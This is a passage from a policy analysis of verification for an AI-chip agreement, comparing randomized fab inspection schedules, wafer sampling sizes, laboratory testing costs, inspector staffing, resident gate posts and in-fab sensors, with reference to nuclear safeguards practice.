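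### If nothing is certain at the year's end

The expected times in the table also depend on the final check. Nuclear plants have a yearly inventory that serves as this check, but a fab might have no equivalent. With one visit a year at p = 10% and no final check, a continuing violation that began just after a visit would go undetected for ten years on average, compared with 10.9 months in the model.

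The recommended dates would also be poor advice. At p = 10%, the model puts the year's only visit in the first five weeks, because a weak visit is useful only if it comes long before the final check. Without that check, the operator could start a violation after five weeks and have nearly eleven months without a visit.

A large annual sample could partly replace the inventory. Testing 459 wafers at the end of each year would give a 99% chance of detecting the continuing violation, if the test is perfect and inspectors can reach every wafer. But a sample of wafers in process can't detect a short run that ended in September, whereas a nuclear inventory can reveal that material left months ago because the measured stock no longer matches the records.

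### Rules for a fab schedule

These results suggest fixing the average number of visits and letting the actual number vary. At the start of each month, inspectors could decide at random whether to visit, with a one-in-three chance of a visit on a random day that month. They would average four visits a year, with seven or more in about one year in 15 and none in about one year in 130.

If governments find such variation unacceptable, they can safely set a minimum frequency for visits but not a maximum. Requiring a visit after five months without one only makes a visit more likely when one is overdue. But if inspectors may come no more than four times a year, the operator knows after the fourth visit that it is safe to begin a violation. The same problem arises at the end of the agreement, so inspectors should not announce which visit will be the last.

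After each visit, there should also be a real chance of another one soon. If visits occur at random at a constant average rate of one per quarter, the chance of a visit in the next month is always 28%. An agreement with regular quarterly visits could approximate this by adding a return visit within a month after one visit in four, chosen at random. For the rushed run, the chance of finding the masks would rise from zero to 2.5%. If the operator made such a run every quarter for ten years, the return visits would have a 64% chance of catching at least one. They would add an average of one visit a year.

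Inspectors should draw each date as late as they can. If they drew all forty dates of a ten-year agreement at the outset and the list leaked, the operator would find about six gaps long enough for the whole short run. That would be worse than a published periodic schedule, which at least guarantees a visit every three months. If inspectors made a draw each week instead, there would be no list to leak. According to Sanborn and Lu, experts at a 1991 IAEA meeting raised secrecy as a practical problem, along with the effect on inspectors' morale and how to report on a facility that the draw had not selected.

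How often inspectors visit should depend on how quickly the operator could cheat. In the early 1980s, an international project on centrifuge enrichment plants settled on 4 to 12 unannounced visits a year to the centrifuge halls. Sanborn and Lu explain that the number for each plant would depend on how long the operator needed to convert it to make highly enriched uranium. At a fab, the corresponding time is the length of the shortest run that would produce a useful number of chips. In *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time*, Lu proposes a scheme that aims to meet both a deadline and a target detection probability, and argues that visits that can begin at any time are more effective.

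### Arriving without warning

A random inspection date is of little use if the operator learns of it a week ahead. Nuclear inspectors have shown that much shorter notice is possible. In a trial at a General Electric fuel plant in the United States from 1989 to 1990, they came on two hours' notice, though this meant solving several practical problems first. In a Swedish trial at the fuel maker ABB Atom in 1995 and 1996, they reached the process area within 30 minutes, and Sanborn and Lu report that the operator favoured the approach. Even with such short notice at ABB Atom, material from one customer's batch could have replaced material from another's, and there were too few resources for an adequate chance of detecting defects.

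Even two hours may be too long at a fab, because the operator could carry out a set of masks by then. If the masks are all it has to hide, the 10% chance of finding them falls to zero under any inspection schedule.

Inspectors' travel could also warn the operator. If inspectors had to apply for a visa before each trip, the host government would know of the visit weeks ahead, and in a state-backed violation it would tell the operator. To prevent this, the host would have to issue multiple-entry visas in advance to a pool of inspectors large enough that refusing a few of them would not stop the visits. Border officials would still see the inspectors arrive, unless they lived near the fab. That is more practical here than in most industries because there are few advanced fabs.

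Entering the cleanroom, where air filters keep out dust, causes a further delay. Because a little dust can ruin chips, inspectors must wear protective suits, and someone must clean every instrument before it goes inside. Inspectors also need safety training, but this could take place months before a visit, and the instruments could stay at the fab in a sealed cabinet. Inspectors would still have to change clothes and pass through the entrance, and in that time the automated transport system could move dozens of wafer carriers.

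A sealed computer could record the position of every carrier at the moment inspectors announce themselves. This would disrupt production less than stopping the transport system whenever they arrived. Inspectors could then draw their sample from that list and ask the operator to explain why any selected carrier had moved by the time they reached it. Ordinary production would explain many of the moves, but not why a carrier had left its route for a closed area.

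## Choosing how often to visit and how much to sample

Suppose the parties to an agreement want a 90% chance of catching the short run at the imaginary fab, even if the operator knows the inspection dates and starts the run just after a visit. Inspectors could make a few visits with large samples or many visits with small ones.

In the simplest case, the illicit share stays at 1% for the whole visible window of five and a half months. Inspectors then have to test 230 wafers while the run is in the fab, no matter how they divide the tests among visits.

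| Time between visits | Visits inside the window | Wafers per visit | Wafers per year | Yearly cost, in wafer tests, if each visit also costs as much as 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | no sample is enough | – | – |
| 3 months | 1 | 230 | 920 | 1,120 |
| 2 months | 2 | 115 | 690 | 990 |
| 1 month | 5 | 46 | 552 | 1,152 |
| 1 week | 23 | 10 | 520 | 3,120 |

Half-yearly visits fail because the operator can complete the run between two of them. The other plans all reach 90%, and those with more frequent visits need fewer wafers per year. Only one quarterly visit is sure to fall inside the window, so inspectors have to test 230 wafers every three months, whereas weekly visits let them spread the same 230 wafers over more than five months.

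Each visit also has a fixed cost, because inspectors have to travel, get into the cleanroom, check the list of wafers and write a report however many wafers they test. If this equals the cost of testing 50 wafers, visits every two months are the cheapest plan in the table. Monthly visits would be cheaper if the fixed cost were below the cost of testing 23 wafers, and quarterly visits if it were above the cost of testing 115.

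The figure of 50 is an assumption, but nuclear inspections suggest it is reasonable. Avenhaus and Krieger report that an inspector at a store for spent nuclear fuel needs about five minutes to check a seal, but has only two or three hours for this during a one-day visit. If the working day is eight hours, the other five or six would be enough to check another 60 to 72 seals. If testing a wafer takes as long as checking a seal, 50 is therefore about right for inspectors who live nearby, and much too low for those who have to fly in.

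### When the illicit share rises and falls

By the same reasoning, visits every four months would lower the total further, to 840, since one would always fall inside the window, but the illicit share is down to 0.5% four months after the first illicit start. During the short run, the share never reaches 1%, so every plan in the table has less than a 90% chance of catching the run. The monthly plan has a chance of about 68%.

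The next table gives the sample size that restores a 90% chance of detection. The last column shows how well the larger samples would detect the rushed run, in which the operator makes 300 illicit wafers within three months.

| Time between visits | Chance of detection with the original sample | Wafers per visit for 90% | Wafers per year | Yearly cost with 50 per visit | Chance of catching the rushed run |
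|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 68% (230 wafers) | 460 | 1,380 | 1,530 | 0% |
| 3 months | 85% (230) | 276 | 1,104 | 1,304 | 0% |
| 2 months | 74% (115) | 197 | 1,182 | 1,482 | 48% |
| 1 month | 68% (46) | 92 | 1,104 | 1,704 | 46% |
| 1 week | 66% (10) | 22 | 1,144 | 3,744 | 51% |

Quarterly visits are now the cheapest. More frequent visits no longer reduce the amount of testing, because inspectors must test about 1,100 wafers a year at any interval up to three months. Inspectors who visit monthly instead of quarterly have three chances to pick each illicit wafer rather than one, but they test a third as many wafers each time.

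If visits are more than three months apart, some illicit wafers enter and leave the fab between them. At four months, inspectors need to test a quarter more wafers per year than at three. At five months, only 100 illicit wafers may be in the fab at the next visit, and inspectors would have to test nearly 1,400 wafers per visit. The interval between visits should therefore be no longer than the cycle time unless visits are very expensive. Four-monthly visits become cheaper than quarterly ones only when the fixed cost of a visit exceeds the cost of testing 276 wafers. Long journeys could raise it that high. Four inspectors who each spent two working days travelling could have tested 768 wafers in that time, at five minutes each.

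The rushed run fits between two quarterly visits, which is a reason to visit more often than cost alone would suggest. Visits every two months cost about 14% more than quarterly ones and have a 48% chance of catching the run. Nuclear inspectors already visit some plants about this often. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a reactor fuel factory in Lingen, Germany, that inspectors visit every six to eight weeks, in addition to a yearly inventory.

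Another remedy is to visit at random times. Quarterly visits that each sample 276 wafers would then have a 37% chance of catching the rushed run, but their chance of catching the ordinary short run would fall from 90% to 69%, because sometimes no visit would take place during that run.

### Paying for a higher target

With one visit per quarter, inspectors need to sample 83 wafers per visit for a 50% chance of catching the short run, 276 for a 90% chance and 551 for a 99% chance. Including the fixed cost, the 50% plan costs 532 a year and the 90% plan costs 1,304. The 50% plan would still deter a state with more to lose than to gain, but it would miss half of the runs that went ahead.

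If the test wrongly flags one legitimate wafer in 1,000, the 90% plan also produces roughly one false alarm a year at each compliant fab.

The continuing violation is far easier to catch. Every plan in the second table has about a 99% chance of finding it within six months of the first illicit start. If inspectors only had to catch this violation, 58 wafers per quarter would give a 90% chance of detection within a year, and six per quarter would give 90% over the ten years of the agreement. Most of the 1,104 wafers a year are therefore needed only to catch a run that lasts less than six months.

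### Why fewer visits are better for seals

Avenhaus and Krieger make a similar comparison for a store of about 100 casks of spent nuclear fuel, each with a seal. They assume the operator breaks one seal to remove fuel, so inspectors who check 84 of the 100 seals have an 84% chance of finding the broken one. Inspectors can visit at the end of each of the first three quarters, and a year-end inventory finds any broken seal they missed.

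The aim is to keep the expected detection time to about two quarters. Suppose inspectors make all three visits and miss the broken seal with probability β each time. If the operator breaks the seal at the start of the year, the expected detection time in quarters is

1 + β + β² + β³

The violation always lasts through the first quarter. It lasts through the second if the first visit misses it, through the third if the first two visits miss it, and through the fourth if all three do. If each visit misses it with probability β, its expected duration is 1 + β + β² + β³ quarters. This equals 2 when β is about 0.54, so inspectors have to check 46 seals per visit. If they make only one visit and choose its date at random with the best probabilities, the expected duration is 11/6 + β quarters for small β. To keep it at 2 quarters, they need a β of about 1/6 and have to check 84 seals.

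| Visits before the inventory | Seals per visit | Seals per year | Checking time at 5 minutes per seal | Inspector-days, at 2.5 hours of checking per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 7 hours | 3 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 4 |
| 3 | 46 | 138 | 11 hours 30 minutes | 6 |

One visit is cheapest, even without counting travel. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that this could change if inspectors cannot check 84 seals in a day, because overhead costs might then make more than one inspection cheaper. But if inspectors spend two and a half hours a day checking, one large visit still takes the fewest days.

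A missed visit to the store only delays detection, because a broken seal stays broken until the year-end inventory. At the fab, if the visits miss a short run, its wafers are gone and later visits cannot sample them.

In both places, fewer and larger visits save overhead as long as the evidence is still there when inspectors arrive. At the fab, this requires a visit at least every three months, so quarterly visits are the cheapest plan in the second table.

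### Dividing a fixed effort among fabs

An inspectorate would also have to decide how to divide its staff among fabs. Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger study this problem in *Effort Bounded Inspections* (2022), published in the bulletin of ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research. They divide a fixed amount of effort among facilities, not among visits over time. Their model assumes that more effort at a facility raises the chance of detection there, and that a state commits a violation at one facility at most.

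To deter the state, inspectors must make detection likely enough at every facility that the state expects no gain from cheating. If they have more effort available than this requires, they can use the surplus anywhere. If they have less, they should focus on the facilities where an undetected violation would gain the state most, and divide their effort so that the state expects the same gain from cheating at any of them. They should leave a facility uninspected if an undetected violation there would gain the state less than that.

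Suppose a state has the imaginary fab and a larger one with 120,000 wafers in process, and could make the same short run at either. If the state would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from succeeding, inspectors need a 50% chance of detection at each fab to deter it. With quarterly visits, that means sampling 83 wafers per visit at the smaller fab and 166 at the larger, for a total of 249. If inspectors split the 249 equally instead, they would have a 65% chance of detection at the smaller fab but only 41% at the larger, so the state would cheat at the larger one.

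Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger also apply their model to customs officers searching ships for drugs. The chance of finding drugs in a ship rises with search time, but each extra hour adds less than the one before. The search time needed to deter smuggling on a ship is proportional to the expected time to find drugs there, and it increases with the ratio of the smuggler's gain to the punishment. Officers can spend less time on small ships but still need to search them.

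In their nuclear example, inspectors can check fewer fuel elements if a violator has to take more of them. When a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors have to check half the fuel elements in a store if replacing one with a dummy is enough for a bomb, but only about 29% if the state has to replace two. Similarly, fab inspections need more testing if the parties want to detect smaller runs. An agreement designed to catch runs of 250 wafers would need about twice as much testing as one designed to catch runs of 500.

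Nobody has reliable values for a state's gains and losses, but equal treatment of all fabs is a poor default even without them.

### What it costs to test a wafer

The plans count every wafer test as one unit of cost, but the cost depends greatly on what inspectors want to learn. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) explain in *CRESS* that analysts who fully examine a finished chip first remove it from its package and photograph the die. They then cut a cross-section, which reveals the materials and the manufacturing process. After that, they strip the die layer by layer, take up to 1,000 electron microscope images of each layer, and reconstruct the circuit from the images.

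Reconstructing a whole AI chip this way would be far too slow for routine inspections. At one nanometre per pixel and two microseconds per pixel, a single-beam electron microscope would need about 50 years to image one layer of an 800 mm² die. Multi-beam microscopes are faster, but removing the layers evenly is also hard. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) thin the silicon from the back to less than five micrometres, etch away the rest with a gas, and then remove the wiring with a beam of argon ions. They note that the industry's roadmap lists full-chip delayering as a significant challenge.

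Published research is further behind. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of work on reverse engineering hardware, found only four publications on chips with FinFETs, a transistor type manufacturers introduced around 2012. It found none on the newer gate-all-around transistors and concludes that nobody can properly verify chips from current manufacturing processes. Even for older chips, perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because mistakes in preparing a sample can be irreversible. Commercial and government laboratories may be able to do more than they publish.

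Fab inspectors could usually stop once they have a photograph of the die, which shows its size and the arrangement of its main blocks. Courbon (2019), in *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis*, similarly checks a chip's authenticity by imaging a single layer, which costs much less than a full reconstruction.

Some imaging does not damage the chip. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, and *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes photographing chips through their backs with slightly modified ordinary cameras. The images show blocks of memory and other large structures but not individual logic gates. The back of the silicon has to be exposed, as it is on a wafer. Huang tested the method on finished chips, and a wafer in process is thicker and might need a different light source. Inspectors could also photograph the front with an ordinary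 microscope once enough of the pattern is on the wafer.

Prices for destructive analysis are hard to find. ReversePCB's *Professional IC Reverse Engineering & Technical Analysis*, a page advertising a commercial service, lists basic structural analysis from about $5,000 and full circuit extraction for advanced chips from $50,000. At those starting prices, analysing one die from each of 1,104 wafers a year would cost about $5.5 million for basic analysis or $55 million for full extraction. A large contract might lower the price per die, but the most advanced chips could cost far more.

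The laboratory's equipment is expensive too. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) puts the price of a thermal imaging system for locating circuits in a working chip at about $200,000 and that of an optical probing system at $1 million or more, though laboratories can rent equipment or hire an analyst for much less. Neither system could examine an unfinished chip, because the chip does not work yet. An inspectorate could use one laboratory for all the fabs it inspects, so the price of the equipment would matter less than the cost of each analysis.

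Time may be the greater problem. According to TechInsights' *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering*, even a high-level teardown may take weeks. ReversePCB gives 2 to 12 weeks for extracting a full circuit. If inspectors took an illicit wafer three months after the run began and the laboratory needed twelve weeks, they would have the result only a few days before a six-month detection deadline. If they took the wafer at four months, the result would come after the deadline.

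Inspectors would therefore do best to photograph every wafer in the sample and destroy very few. The IAEA plans nuclear inspections in a similar way. *SAMPLAN*, by Bevill, Binner and Norman, describes software that combines many cheap non-destructive measurements with fewer precise destructive ones to reach a target detection probability at the lowest cost, including inspectors' time, shipping, the burden on laboratories and disruption to the facility.

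At the fab, inspectors would use destructive tests mainly to confirm an alarm. Five randomly chosen wafers per quarterly visit would have only a 4% chance of including one from the short run. But a few random laboratory tests would also check whether the photographs fail to reveal a disguised design. Destroying all 1,104 wafers instead would reduce the fab's output by about 0.5%.

### What it costs to send inspectors

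In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or two to three per facility on average. They estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors.

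Suppose a team of four spends five working days on each quarterly visit to a fab, including travel. Inspecting twenty fabs would then take 1,600 working days a year, the work of about seven full-time inspectors. At the pay given above, their salaries would total less than $1 million a year. Travel, laboratories and support staff would add to this, and might well cost more than the salaries.

Hiring could be difficult even if the budget is small. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. Fab inspectors would need to know about chip manufacturing instead, so the gap between inspectors' pay and industry pay would probably be smaller, but the industry they inspect could also hire them. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise.

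### Inspectors who stay at the gate

Inspectors could live next to the fab instead of visiting it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors did this for thirteen years at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. They watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah in the same way.

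Resident inspectors at the imaginary fab could check finished wafers as they leave. The fab ships 800 lots a month. If inspectors chose one outgoing lot in nine at random and tested one wafer from it, they would test about three wafers a day, or 1,067 a year. The short run has 20 lots, so the chance that inspectors choose none of them is (8/9)²⁰, or about 9.5%. They would catch the run about 90% of the time, with roughly as much testing as the quarterly visits need.

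They would also have a 76% chance of catching the 12-lot rushed run. Timing the run would not help the operator, because every lot has to pass the gate. Finished wafers are easier to recognise. But detection comes at the end of the process, whereas an inspector inside the building might find an illicit wafer before it is complete.

Guarding a gate is harder at a fab than at a missile factory. Moving a missile takes a large vehicle, but one person can carry 25 wafers, and the short run would fit in 20 carriers. Inspectors would need to control every exit, including those for waste, spare parts and staff, and the operator might object to the searches this requires. Inspectors could also compare the number of wafers leaving with the number started, though the operator could report some of the missing wafers as scrap.

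Staffing a post day and night takes about five people, so posts at twenty fabs would need about 100 inspectors, as many as the OPCW has. Their salaries would total $8 million to $13 million a year, more than ten times the total for the visiting teams. Covering only the two or three plants that Scher and colleagues think make most AI chips would take 10 to 15 people. Their draft agreement already provides for a continuous presence once AI chips are in use, with inspectors initially having ongoing physical access to them.

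For a company with valuable secrets, a gate post has an advantage over visits because inspectors don't need to enter the production area. But they would still see finished wafers and the customer designs on them. Spending years next to a plant would also give them more opportunities to recruit staff or learn about its suppliers than visiting for a few days every quarter.

The missile treaty made this easier to accept because each side had inspectors at a factory in the other's country. A similar exchange may be impossible for advanced fabs because they are concentrated in a few places. A country with a leading fab would expose much more than a country without one. Inspectors from a neutral international body could reduce this concern. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution about 47% of the time, compared with 5% for bilateral treaties.

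### Sensors as the main layer

A 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, from an arms control centre at Uppsala University, would make continuous monitoring the main layer of verification, with on-site inspections as a backstop. They would monitor electricity use, semiconductor exports, patterns in the use of cloud services, and data that companies provide voluntarily. They base the proposal on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, in which institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

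That comparison shows what institutions have preferred, not how often their sensors caught a violation. The data sources are also better suited to data centres than to fabs. An undeclared lot of AI chips would use about as much electricity as the phone chips it replaces, and the operator would leave it out of the export figures. To catch the short run, sensors would have to be inside the fab, for example recording which masks the lithography machines load.

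*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes replacing on-site inspections of American and Russian nuclear forces with satellite monitoring. Each side would help by taking measures such as opening missile silo doors as a satellite passes. Morić and Korda argue that such an agreement would be easier to negotiate, though it would leave some uncertainty. The two countries largely followed the SALT II arms treaty until 1986 without on-site inspections, even though it never came into force. Satellites can count silos and bombers but cannot see inside a fab to tell what it is making.

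Sensors inside the fab could reduce the number of wafers that inspectors have to test. If the sensors had a 60% chance of catching the short run, independently of the visits, inspectors would need to test only 166 wafers per quarterly visit, instead of 276, for an overall 90% chance of catching it. This would save 440 wafer tests a year, which alone would justify the sensors if they cost less to run than those tests. With only a 20% chance of catching the run, they would save 108 tests a year. They would also help detect the rushed run.

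Companies might rather have a sensor that reports only mask numbers or carrier counts than have foreign engineers walk through the cleanroom. But a camera that runs all day could reveal far more about the process than a short visit, so the parties would have to agree on what each device records. Avenhaus and Krieger describe electronic seals, already used in nuclear storage, that inspectors can read from outside the hall, away from the radiation near the casks. Inspectors could use such seals on closed areas of the fab.

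Sensors cannot completely replace visits, because the operator controls the building they are in. Inspectors have to install them, look for tampering and investigate when one fails. If every sensor depends on the same list of masks, the operator could defeat them all by falsifying that list. Testing wafers would provide a separate check.

For a handful of leading fabs, the strongest arrangement would combine a small post at the gate, narrowly designed sensors inside, and occasional visits to test wafers in process. It would need a manageable number of staff, and inspectors would spend little time near the most sensitive equipment. If a government refused a permanent foreign presence, visits every two months with sensors between them would be the better compromise. Inspectors could visit less often if a fab would need extensive changes before it could make AI chips, as long as sensors or satellites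 would reveal those changes.

Sensors can also make visits easier to accept. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the IAEA planned to give German fuel stores 24 hours' notice of random inspections instead of arriving unannounced. It gives such notice where surveillance covers the time until the inspectors arrive, and they review the recordings when they get there. With a day's notice, a fab could protect its secrets more easily, and inspectors would see from the sealed record of carrier movements what it had moved.
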